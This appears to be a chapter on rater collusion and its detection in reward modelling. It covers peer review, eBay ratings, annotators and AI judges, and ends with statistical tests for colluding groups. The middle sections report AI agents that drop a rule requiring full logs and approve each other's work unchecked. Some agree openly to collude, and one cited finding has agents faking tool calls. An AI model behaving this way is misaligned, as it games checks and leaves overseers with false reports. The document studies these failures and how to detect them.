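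Raters can also help their allies by marking down everyone else. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied both tactics under rules that make reviews more valuable to the reviewers. In 2027, for example, the ICLR conference will count authors as qualified reviewers only if they have had papers accepted at major conferences. In the standard simulation, 500 agents wrote and reviewed papers over 20 rounds. Colluders gave allies the top score, and saboteurs scored rivals two levels below their honest opinion.

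For every 1% of reviews that were dishonest, collusion changed 4.4% of the accepted list and sabotage changed 0.7%. But sabotage lowered the correlation between scores and true quality by 0.20, while collusion lowered it by 0.002. Collusion lowered the correlation more in CABAL, probably because bidding helped colluders get assigned to each other's papers. Li and colleagues assigned reviewers at random in their standard simulation, so few papers went to an ally.

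Belonging to a colluding group makes sabotage more worthwhile. Pushing a rival off the accepted list frees one place, which any of the papers next in line might take. If there are 50 such papers and one is the saboteur's, the act is worth a fiftieth of an acceptance. If five allies each have a paper in line and care about each other's success as much as their own, it is worth a tenth, with the same risk of being caught. Members therefore have a reason to vote as rater F did in the invented table, as well as to praise one another.

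Li and colleagues also ran the game with language models making the decisions. DeepSeek agents in colluding groups sabotaged outsiders at 75% of opportunities, compared with 12% for agents outside the groups. When the researchers told group members to count only their own acceptances, the rate was still 39%. Agents using another model, Qwen, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. A simulated agent that maximised only its own acceptances showed no such effect. The language models may have picked up a bias towards their own group from human writing, but this isn't evidence that human reviewers would act the same way.

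How much a group can achieve depends on how often its members get to rate one another. If a paper has R reviewers chosen at random from a pool of A people, and its author has m allies in the pool, the expected number of allies among the reviewers is

E = Rm / (A − 1).

When reviewers are assigned at random, the chance that a paper gets at least one ally as a reviewer is never higher than E, the expected number of allies among its reviewers. For a group of 20 in a pool of 10,000, with four reviewers per paper, E is 0.0076, and the simulated group got only 0.24% of its papers accepted through collusion. That share was 71% when the conference granted 30% of allies' bids to review the group's papers. With 19 allies bidding on a paper, at least one almost always succeeds, however large the pool is.

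Collusion shows up in averages if it spreads far enough. In an area of 100 researchers, a single colluding group of 10 lowered the total quality of the accepted papers by 0.5%, a group of 50 by 14.8% and a group of 90 by 41.2%. Collusion is easiest to overlook when the group is small. In reward modelling, a small group could likewise badly misrate a few outputs while hardly changing the overall share of outputs rated good.

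### Reciprocal ratings on eBay

The peer-review results come from simulations, but eBay's ratings came from real people using a nearly binary scale. Until 2007, the buyer and the seller could each rate a transaction positive, neutral or negative, and eBay published each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a rating, both ratings were positive about 98% of the time.

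Part of this agreement came from people responding to each other's ratings. About 70% of buyers and 70% of sellers left ratings, so if they had decided independently, both would have done so in 49% of transactions, but both did in 64%. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already left one, and 51% of the time otherwise.

The correlation between buyers' and sellers' ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Shared annoyance at a bad transaction wouldn't by itself explain such a large difference. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of a buyer's negative rating, compared with three days after a positive one.

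Bolton and colleagues conclude that sellers were retaliating, and that fear of retaliation stopped some buyers from complaining. In more than 70% of the cases where only the buyer left a bad rating, the buyer had rated second, after the seller had already committed to a positive rating. Traders learned that others would rate them as they rated others, which was enough to inflate the ratings without any agreement among them.

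In May 2007, as Klein and colleagues describe, eBay let buyers add anonymous ratings of the seller on four criteria. Sellers couldn't rate buyers in the same way, so they couldn't answer a bad score with one of their own. The old two-way ratings stayed in place. Bolton and colleagues, who advised eBay on the change, had also considered hiding each side's rating until the other could no longer respond. In their laboratory markets, changing how ratings reached the other side made ratings more accurate and increased trust.

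They also warn against removing reciprocity altogether, because it encourages satisfied traders to leave ratings, and without it dissatisfied traders could be overrepresented. eBay also let the two sides agree to withdraw their ratings. This gave sellers a further reason to retaliate, since they could then offer to withdraw the buyer's bad rating if the buyer withdrew theirs. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, tested this option in the laboratory and found that, although it was meant to settle disputes, it led people to distort their ratings strategically and reduced trust.

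### What applies to paid annotators

Paid annotators may work together for months and can easily compare notes in a group chat. But they mostly rate outputs written by AI models, so they gain nothing from a colleague's good vote. The benefit B in the patience formula is therefore close to zero, and no amount of patience makes it worthwhile to trade good votes. The benefit returns if annotators write example answers for colleagues to rate or check each other's work, especially if they can see who gave which vote.

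Paying or keeping annotators for agreeing with each other creates a different incentive. Suppose two annotators, A and B, earn a bonus whenever their votes match, and B votes good on everything. If A would honestly vote good 70% of the time, A earns the bonus 70% of the time by voting honestly, but every time by always voting good, which also saves A the reading. A's false votes therefore benefit A directly, whereas an inflated peer review helps only the partner. Because neither annotator gains by breaking the deal, it can last even if they are impatient, can't see each other's votes and don't belong to a group that remembers who cheated.

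The peer-review and eBay studies don't measure how often annotators inflate one another's ratings, but the size of the pool limits how often they could. If 20 of 1,000 annotators collude and the organiser assigns three at random to each output, about 0.1% of outputs get two or more colluders. In a specialist team of 20 with five colluders, 14% of outputs do.

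## How AI raters come to approve one another's work

AI agents can learn to rate everything as good, like annotators who earn a bonus for agreeing with each other. This can happen without a deal between them, even when they are rewarded for accuracy instead of agreement. If most of the work is good and they can't check it, approving all of it earns more points than rejecting it.

### Two agents that check each other's work

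In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang ran two AI agents, Alice and Bob, through ten episodes. In each episode, each agent used software tools to solve its own task, such as deciding whether a piece of code had a bug. The agents then exchanged messages and voted to accept or reject each other's answer. The instructions allowed an agent to accept an answer only on the basis of the other agent's complete, unsummarised log of tool calls.

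The agents can't send the full log because they have only five rounds of messages of up to 200 characters each, or about 1,000 characters in all, and a log typically has between 3,000 and 17,000. The rule therefore allows them only to vote to reject.

After voting, the agents find out which votes matched the true quality of the work, and each match earns 10 points. Each agent then writes a short private note about why it earned that reward. It keeps its notes and the history of earlier episodes, so it can learn from them.

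Nobody tells the agents to break the rule, and in the first episode they don't. But *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which reused the game and its published records, reports that agents began accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. On ten of the task sequences, both agents accepted in 14% of episodes with Gemma 4 31B and 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, both accepted in 82% of episodes.

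### Why accurate feedback leads to unchecked approval

Suppose the log hasn't arrived and a share p of the other agent's work is correct. Accepting earns 10p points on average, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p). The agents that Luo and colleagues studied most closely solved about 87% of their tasks, so accepting earned about 8.7 points on average and rejecting about 1.3. An agent that followed the rule and rejected the work therefore received accurate feedback in most episodes that its vote had been wrong.

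A developer who trains agents on outcomes might try to fix this by adding a penalty for accepting bad work. Suppose a right vote scores +1, a wrong vote scores −1, and accepting bad work costs a further λ. The average scores are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), and reject: (1 − p) − p.

Accepting without looking scores higher unless λ is at least (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Share of work that is correct | Points for accepting | Points for rejecting | Penalty λ needed |
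|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 70% | 7 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 87% | 8.7 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 36 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 196 |

At 87%, the penalty has to exceed about 11, and this minimum grows without limit as the agents get better at their tasks. A penalty that works today would therefore be too small for next year's model. But with a very large penalty, a few rare mistakes dominate the training signal.

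The agents' private notes show them relaxing the rule that they should reject work when the raw log is missing. After a few rejections that the feedback marked as wrong, one agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing." In the published records, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting switched to accepting at the next vote 63.8% of the time after such a note and 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. This doesn't prove that the notes cause the switch, since the same feedback could produce both the note and the vote.

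### Stopping the reward afterwards

If the reward causes the habit, stopping the reward might end it. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a shorter version of the game and three models: GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. He used 15 pairs of agents per model. Once both agents in a pair had accepted in two episodes, he saved the pair's history, then resumed that same history under different conditions.

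Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work. But once the habit had formed, it persisted even after a notice that rewards had stopped. Both agents still accepted in 56% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 100% with DeepSeek and 97% with Gemini.

Cahyono also tried taking away 10 points for every acceptance without the log. Accepting then earned 10p − 10, which is at most zero, while rejecting earned 10(1 − p), which is at least zero, so rejecting was at least as good whatever the quality of the work. Yet the rates stayed at 66%, 100% and 98%. The agents saw only a lower reward and had four episodes to work out why. A message that named the violation cut the rate to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% for DeepSeek and 86% for Gemini.

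Replacing one agent helped only if the reward had also stopped. The newcomer then always rejected its partner's work, although its partner went on accepting. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. The habit returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 in which both were new. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs accepted each other's work so readily that replacing one agent or both made no difference.

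Wiping both agents' memories ended the habit in every pair, but deleting only the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for their votes usually didn't. Letting the agents send complete logs also worked, and they then accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. These results come from code-checking tasks and from pairs that had formed the habit quickly, so they may overstate how persistent it is in general.

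### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Wiping memory makes agents less useful for long tasks, and an organiser can't always widen the channel between them. Luo and colleagues therefore trained the agents to keep to the rule with their memories intact. During training, the agents saw the same points and feedback as before, but a separate reward, which they didn't see, was used to adjust the model's weights.

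| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log arrived, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting beats accepting by one point regardless of how often the other agent is right, so the developer has no penalty to tune. An agent still does better by getting the log and voting correctly than by rejecting everything, because it scores +1 instead of 0. A simple program, rather than an AI judge, decides whether the log arrived by cutting it into 50-character pieces and checking that at least 99% appear word for word in the messages.

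The training also gives each action its own reward. A vote gets the score in the table, a message gets the average score of the two votes that follow, and a private note gets the score of the agent's next vote. The method then compares each action with the same action in other runs of the same tasks. If it used one total reward per run, a run with fewer bad acceptances than the others would count as a success, and training would reinforce every action in it, including the bad acceptances.

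Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 runs of six episodes and tested it on ten new task sequences of ten episodes each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Single votes that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Votes to accept once the complete log had arrived | 92.0% | 92.3% |

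The trained agents still received feedback that their rejections were wrong, and more than three times as often, because they rejected more work. They wrote notes relaxing the rule in 32% of cases instead of 78%, and seldom acted on them. The change also persisted when the rule was reworded and when messages were limited to 100 and 400 characters.

The agents also needed a reward for their own tasks, because the same weights do the work and check it. Luo and colleagues repeated the first four rounds of training without a reward for solving tasks. In tests of six episodes, both agents then accepted each other's work without the log 25.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% under the full method and 43.3% before training. Task success fell to 80.8%, compared with 86.7% under the full method.

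Training made the agents much better at following the rule, but not much better at spotting bad work. In games where the log could be sent, the published percentages imply that they wrongly accepted bad work in 15 of 200 votes, compared with 18 before training. Nearly all of the drop in wrong acceptances came from games where the log could not arrive, in which the trained agents rejected almost everything.

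The experiment tested only pairs of agents, using one model in one game, so it is unknown how the method would work in a large group. The method also needs a rule whose evidence a program can check, such as "accept the code only after the tests pass". Many good-or-bad ratings depend on rules like "accept the answer if it is helpful", which don't meet this requirement. The agents must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. Luo and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that agents in a hacking incident at OpenAI in July 2026 had faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

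### A shared habit more than an exchange of favours

Most of the agents' behaviour is not collusion by the test in the first section, because a rater would not go back to honest votes if the other's favours stopped. Shi, Zhang and Yang call the behaviour collusion, though, and so do the studies that followed.

Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a trained one that almost never accepted its work. The untrained agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its votes, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent. In Cahyono's experiment, some agents were given a new partner that always rejected. GPT-6-Luna agents still accepted 73% of the time, DeepSeek agents 99% and Gemini agents 56%. Gemini agents had accepted 100% of the time with their old partner, so their votes depended partly on who was voting on their work in return, or perhaps on the new partner's reminders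 of the rule. Nine of the 45 pairs had openly agreed to accept each other's work, which is collusion on any definition. For the rest, the simplest explanation is that both agents received the same feedback and each learned from it to accept.

The difference matters for prevention. Strangers who trade inflated peer reviews depend on each other's promises, so hiding who voted for whom can break up the deal. These agents had made no deal that hiding votes could break up. Limiting their messages, a seemingly sensible precaution against collusion, kept the evidence from reaching them.

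### What unchecked approval would do to a reward model

Neither study trained a reward model on the agents' votes, so what follows is an inference. Suppose 87 of 100 outputs are good. A rater who approves all 100 is right 87% of the time. A second rater reads every output, approves 77 of the good ones and rejects 10 of the 13 bad ones, and is also right 87% of the time. The second rater votes good on 89% of the good outputs and 23% of the bad ones. The first votes good on every output, so those votes contain no information about which output is better.

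An organiser who picks AI judges by their accuracy on mostly good outputs could therefore end up with judges that approve everything, and training a judge to maximise that accuracy could produce the same habit. The table of penalties suggests that a test set with equal numbers of good and bad outputs would expose this habit, because approving everything would then score no better than rejecting everything.

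If raters who approve everything judge all outputs equally often, they only shrink the gaps between good rates, as in the earlier example of a group that always votes good. They do more damage if they judge only some of the outputs. For example, if AI agents approve all of one another's answers while people rate everyone else's honestly, the reward model learns to favour whatever style the agents' answers share.

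Training agents to reject without evidence would cause the opposite error if the organiser recorded each rejection as a bad vote. In the game with short messages, about 87% of those bad votes would go to good work. A rater who can't check an output should leave the cell empty, so raters need a third option besides good and bad.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges also approve the same bad outputs without feedback or contact. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine judges from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority's label counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39. Nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones by the formula in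 the first section.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%), whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

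Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

More complex ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on the first set, slightly below a simple majority. At best, it closed about a tenth of the gap to independent judges. The method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so judges who share a mistake can look reliable.

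More accurate judges may share more of their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairwise comparisons. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different developers didn't reduce this overlap. Among six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 within the same developer. The three judges made only about 30 mistakes each, so a few wrong labels in the answer key could account for part of the overlap.

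Mixing strong and weak judges reduced the overlap. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07, and a panel of eleven that combined both kinds was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.4 for the three leading models. A varied panel is less likely to be swayed by one shared mistake, but the variety did not make up for weaker judgement, as the majority vote of the three leading models was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

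### Judges that favour familiar answers

Errors that raters share can affect their ratings of any author's work, but AI judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. This bias is easy to mismeasure, because the answers a judge prefers from its own family may be better.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two with 9,312 pairwise judgements. Models from four open families answered 194 prompts, and a larger or smaller model from each family judged every pairing in both orders. No judge saw its own answers. Awuni and colleagues compared the support a family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges.

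| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

Every judge gave its own family extra support, averaging 6.7 points (calculated from unrounded figures). Simply comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would have made Qwen look very biased and Yi not biased at all, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Adjusting for human verdicts on the same answers barely changed the effect.

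Familiarity may explain much of AI judges' preference for answers from their own model family. Judges found each token in those answers about twice as predictable as tokens in other families' answers. Controlling for predictability in a statistical model removed 61% of the effect, though this is only a correlation. The judges were also older models, and their choices were inconsistent. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases.

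A preference of 6.7 percentage points would be enough to influence training. If a judge picks the familiar one of two equally good answers 56.7% of the time, the standard model of pairwise choice scores the familiar answer 0.27 higher. With β = 0.1, the formula for the ideal trained system then predicts that a system equally likely to write either answer before training would write the familiar one about 15 times as often as the other afterwards.

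Judges that see their own answers show a similar preference, but its apparent size depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical evaluation, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did. This was true even of the two Qwen judges, which ranked their own answers below most of their competitors. Terra, a GPT model and a strict judge, scored its own answer 0.75 points lower than the other judges did but still favoured it, ranking it above 93.7% of its competitors. In a table of good-or-bad votes, strictness could hide the same preference until the organiser corrected for each rater's leniency.

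Another approach is to compare a judge's verdicts on its own answers with the verdicts of more trusted judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the standard and found that both the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training affected its self-preference. But the comparison will miss any bias that the trusted judges share with the tested judge, and correlated errors suggest they may share some.

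### Judges that see what others think

When AI agents work in a group, the judge of the final answer may also see their discussion. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) tested whether seeing it changes the judge's rating in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*. An agent answered a question, saw six invented responses attributed to named people, and answered again. The responses were all correct, all wrong in the same way, or evenly split. AI judges then rated the agent's new answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six responses and once with them. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in ratings had to come from what the judge saw.

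The experiment used 500 questions from each of three tests, with four small open models serving as both agents and judges. Two OpenAI models also served as judges on one of the tests, which covers common misconceptions. On that test, a text classifier estimated that an answer had a 14.2% chance, on average, of supporting the wrong claim when the agent had seen no responses. A false consensus of six wrong responses raised this to 32.6%, a larger change than the drop to 9.0% after six correct ones.

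The judges reacted differently to the same responses on the test of misconceptions. Mistral 7B rated answers higher when the six people were right and lower when they were wrong. Four of the other judges did the reverse, and Qwen2.5 7B hardly changed its ratings. Votes cast after reading a discussion therefore aren't comparable with votes cast without it. The results don't show that any judge was following the crowd, because the measure records whether the six people were right, not whether the answer agreed with them. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges could rate each answer blind first and then report whether the discussion changes their rating.

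The judges also struggled to recognise correct answers by themselves. On average, they rated correct answers 3.91 and wrong answers 2.32. When they were shown the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. Judges this unsure of the facts can be more easily influenced by other things they see. However, the responses were scripted, and real discussions might affect judges differently.

### Ranking models by their peers' votes

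In *AGENTS-AS-PEERS*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had twelve AI models take on every role researchers have at a peer-reviewed conference. Each model wrote 35 questions, answered all 420, and scored every answer from 1 to 10. This produced 55,440 judgements, excluding the models' scores for their own answers. The models judged everything three times, and the authors' names or the order of the answers varied between rounds.

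Most models scored their own answers higher than their peers did. Showing the names raised some models' scores and lowered others', and a model gained 0.39 points when its answers always came first instead of in random order. Some judges were much stricter than others, but because every judge scored every model, correcting for this hardly changed the ranking. These differences would matter more in a reward-modelling project, where each output gets only a few raters.

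Peer scores were still a good guide to which models were more accurate. On 264 known-answer questions about common misconceptions, the correlation between a model's average peer score and its accuracy was 0.904, compared with 0.538 for the scores models gave themselves. On maths problems, the correlation for peer scores was 0.873.

The evidence is weaker for single outputs, however, which are what a reward model has to judge. When one of the researchers rated 540 individual answers, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the average peer score. Averaging over hundreds of answers cancels many mistakes that remain in the score of a single answer. The lower figure also reflects the fact that only one person rated the answers and that most of them were good, which left less variation to explain. In the wider set that this researcher checked, eleven answers accepted the same false premise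 about a conference.

The twelve models were not told to compete and had no memory of which models had scored them well. Margalit and colleagues note that excluding self-ratings doesn't stop a model from improving its rank by marking down its rivals, so the ranking may be less reliable if developers start training models to do well in it.

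## Finding colluding groups in a table of votes

An organiser looking for collusion has the table of votes, the record of who wrote each output and usually the time of each vote. None of these alone proves that a vote was a favour, because honest raters also agree with each other and approve one another's good work. The organiser therefore has to estimate how often honest raters would do this, then look for pairs and groups that do it much more often.

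### Estimating quality and leniency

The usual starting point is the Dawid–Skene method. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) developed it for patient records whose true answers are unknown. For good-or-bad votes, the model assumes that every output is truly good or truly bad, and that each rater has one probability of voting good on a good output and another of voting good on a bad one.

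The calculation alternates between outputs and raters:

1. Take each output's share of good votes as a first guess at the probability that it is good.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each rater's two rates.
3. Recalculate each output's probability, giving more weight to raters whose votes separate good outputs from bad ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three raters each vote good on 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. A good vote then multiplies the odds that an output is good by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, and a bad vote divides them by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. If the odds start even, two good votes and one bad vote give odds of 4.5 × 4.5 / 8 = 2.5, or a 72% chance that the output is good. If a rater votes good on everything, each of those votes multiplies the odds by 1 and so has no effect.

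Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if raters err independently given the output's true quality. If one of the two good votes is a copy of the other, the pair provides only one piece of evidence. The odds are then 4.5 / 8 = 0.56, or a 36% chance that the output is good, so counting the copy as a separate vote reverses the verdict.

Copying can also make colluders look accurate. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of three equally accurate workers, two of whom always submit the same label as each other. Their label always wins a majority vote, even when they choose it at random. Colluders can distort Dawid–Skene estimates in the same way, as can AI judges that share mistakes. The organiser should therefore treat the first estimates as provisional and recalculate them without the votes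 of anyone who later looks suspicious.

Another weakness of the model is that it treats all bad outputs as equally easy to recognise. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) contrasts it with GLAD, a model that gives each item its own difficulty but assumes that raters make both kinds of error equally often. Difficulty matters because many honest raters tend to misjudge the same outputs. Suppose raters wrongly approve 5% of obviously bad outputs and 45% of fluent bad ones, and there are equally many of each. The average is 25%, so Dawid–Skene predicts that two independent raters will agree on 62.5% of bad outputs, but they will actually agree on 70.5%.

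The threshold model avoids this error because it gives every output its own quality. It is the better basis for the tests below if there are enough votes to fit it.

For a small panel of AI judges, the organiser can include the dependence in the model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, calculate the log-odds that an output is good as

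b₀ + Σ aⱼvⱼ + Σ bⱼₖvⱼvₖ,

where vⱼ is judge j's vote (1 for good, 0 for bad). The last sum has a term for each pair of judges, so two good votes together can count for more or less than they would separately. With six judges, this model was right 90% of the time on whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed independence. For toxic comments the figures were 79% and 72%, and for faulty summaries 68% and 61%.

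They also prove that adding judges may not fix the errors of a method that assumes judges are independent. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but on some items most of the judges are wrong together. The method counts their agreement as overwhelming evidence for the wrong answer, so its error rate stays the same however many judges are added.

This approach suits panels better than crowds. Six judges form 15 pairs, while 200 raters form 19,900, and most of those pairs will have rated few of the same outputs. A large pair term can also result from shared error rather than collusion.

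### Testing pairs for excess agreement

Two independent raters who each vote good 80% of the time will both vote good on 64% of outputs and both vote bad on 4%, so they agree on 68%. A pair that agrees on 72.5% could still easily be honest. If raters vote good 95% of the time on half of the outputs and 65% of the time on the other half, the average is still 80%, but independent raters will agree on 90.5% of the first half and 54.5% of the second, or 72.5% overall.

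Collecting more votes makes honest pairs more likely to be wrongly suspected of collusion. Over 100 shared outputs, 72.5% is only about one standard error above 68%. Over 1,000, it is three standard errors above, so a typical honest pair would appear to be colluding.

The correct test predicts agreement separately for each shared output. If the fitted model gives the two raters probabilities a and b of voting good, they should agree with probability

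ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Adding these up gives the expected number of agreements. In the example with two kinds of output, the expected number over 100 shared outputs is 72.5, with a standard error of about 4. A pair that agrees on 85 is three standard errors above the expected number. The predictions should come from other raters' votes, because including the pair's own votes would raise the good rates used to predict their agreement.

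Song and colleagues turn excess agreement into an estimate of how often two workers collude. They assume that the pair colludes on a share H of its tasks, always giving the same label there, and works independently on the rest. If independent workers agree at rate A, the pair's total agreement is

H + (1 − H)A.

With A = 0.725 and observed agreement of 0.85, H is 0.125 / 0.275, or 45%. The full method estimates H for every pair together with the workers' error rates and the true labels. It also applies a penalty that sets small values of H to exactly zero, since most pairs do not collude and a false detection is harmful. Because it works pair by pair, the method allows a rater to have different partners on different tasks, which would be impossible if it sorted all raters into separate groups.

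Two good votes are stronger evidence of collusion when nearly everyone else rejects the output than when nearly everyone approves it. To account for this, the organiser can count a good vote as 1 and a bad vote as 0, subtract the predicted probability of a good vote from each rater's vote, and multiply the two remainders. If both raters had a 95% chance of voting good, two good votes contribute 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If both had a 10% chance, they contribute 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The product is negative when the raters disagree, and it averages zero for independent raters.

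Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend checking for this kind of leftover correlation before relying on a model that assumes independence. The survey *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes an earlier detector based on a similar idea. It looked for strong dependence between raters whose ratings diverged from the average.

All of these tests work only if raters have judged some of the same outputs. If each of 20,000 outputs gets votes from three of 1,000 raters, and the organiser assigns the work at random, two raters share an average of 0.12 outputs. Assigning some outputs to many raters makes more comparisons possible and also helps in estimating leniency. If raters choose their own work, a pair that shares ten outputs is unusual, however they voted.

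Excess agreement also misses the simplest form of mutual inflation, in which A and B each falsely vote good only on the other's output. The two votes are in different columns of the table, so the organiser needs the record of who wrote each output to connect them.

### Testing for returned favours

Suppose A has voted on 20 of B's outputs and approved 19 or all 20 of them, while other raters approve such outputs 60% of the time. If A votes like the others, the probability of this is

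20(0.6)¹⁹(0.4) + (0.6)²⁰ = 0.0005.

That looks conclusive for a pair picked in advance, but an organiser who tests every pair will find many such cases. Among 200 raters there are 39,800 ordered pairs, counting A's votes on B's work separately from B's votes on A's. If each rater votes 20 times on every other rater's work, about 21 of these pairs will reach this level by chance.

Requiring the favour in both directions removes nearly all of these hits. Two independent honest raters qualify with a probability of 0.0005 squared, so we expect only about 0.005 chance hits among the 19,900 pairs. This depends on having enough votes. With five votes in each direction, all of them good, an honest pair qualifies with a probability of 0.6%, and about 120 pairs would do so by chance.

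The 60% must also vary by rater. A lenient rater who approves 90% of such outputs has a 39% chance of giving at least 19 good votes out of 20. Twenty such raters form 190 pairs, about 29 of which would appear to be exchanging favours. The organiser should therefore compare A's votes on B's work with A's votes on similar work by other people. Rater E in the invented table, who voted good on everything, would pass this test.

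Shared taste is harder to correct for, because it applies to particular authors. Suppose 200 AI raters come from four model families of 50, and each rater approves its own family's outputs 75% of the time instead of 60%. If A and B belong to the same family, A then has a 2.4% chance of approving at least 19 of 20 outputs by B. Among the 4,900 pairs within families, about three will approve each other's work at that rate. Comparing A's votes on B's work with A's votes on other members of B's family removes most of this effect.

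A group can avoid the two-way test by trading favours in a loop. A approves B's work, B approves C's and C approves A's, so nobody directly repays anyone. Xing and Brian's simulated reviewers used a loop like this. Loops of three also rarely arise by chance. Two hundred raters can form about 2.6 million such loops, but the expected number in which all three favours reach the 0.0005 level is about 0.0004. The organiser can therefore search for loops with few false alarms, provided the model already accounts for each rater's leniency and taste.

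### From pairs to groups

A careful group may leave only weak evidence in each pair of raters. To combine this evidence, the organiser can draw a graph with a dot for each rater and a line between any two whose votes on each other's work are unusually generous. If the threshold for a line is loose enough that 5% of honest pairs meet it, a graph of 200 raters will contain about 1,000 lines by chance, along with about 164 triangles and one set of four raters who are all connected.

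Larger groups are much less likely to arise by chance. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose 12 raters out of 200, but the expected number of groups of 12 with lines between half of their 66 pairs is only about one millionth. A dozen raters can therefore stand out as a group even when no single pair would justify an accusation. The calculation assumes that the lines are independent, so it fails if a block of raters is lenient or shares a model family.

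Checking every possible set of 12 is impossible, so a dense-subgraph search repeatedly removes the rater with the fewest lines and updates the counts until nobody is left. At each stage it calculates the number of lines per remaining rater, and at the end it returns the set for which this was highest. That set is guaranteed to be at least half as dense as the densest one.

Social platforms have a similar problem with accounts that sell likes or follows. The graph there links accounts to pages, and a paid group appears as a block in which nearly every account has liked nearly every page. Popular pages attract dense activity from honest users too, so a like for an obscure page should count as stronger evidence of collusion. Lockstep detection also requires the accounts to act on the same pages at about the same times.

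In *Detecting, Representing and Querying Collusion in Online Rating Systems* (2012), Allahbakhsh, Ignjatovic and colleagues search for complete blocks of this kind, which they call bicliques. A biclique is a set of reviewers and a set of products where every reviewer has rated every product. The researchers find bicliques with frequent itemset mining, a technique for finding combinations that recur across many lists, such as groceries that shoppers often buy together. Here each list contains the products that one reviewer has rated.

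The search starts with individual reviewers and merges those who have rated at least three of the same products. Two would be too few, since honest people with similar interests often rate the same two products. The method then calculates six indicators for each group. The first four estimate how collusive the group looks, and the last two estimate how much damage it could do.

| Indicator | What it measures |
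|---|---|
| Similar scores | How alike the two least similar members' ratings are |
| Similar times | How close together the members rated a product, using the product where they were closest |
| Repeated ratings | How much of the group's rating comes from members who rated one product more than twice |
| Suspicious members | Share of members whose ratings are unusually far from the consensus |
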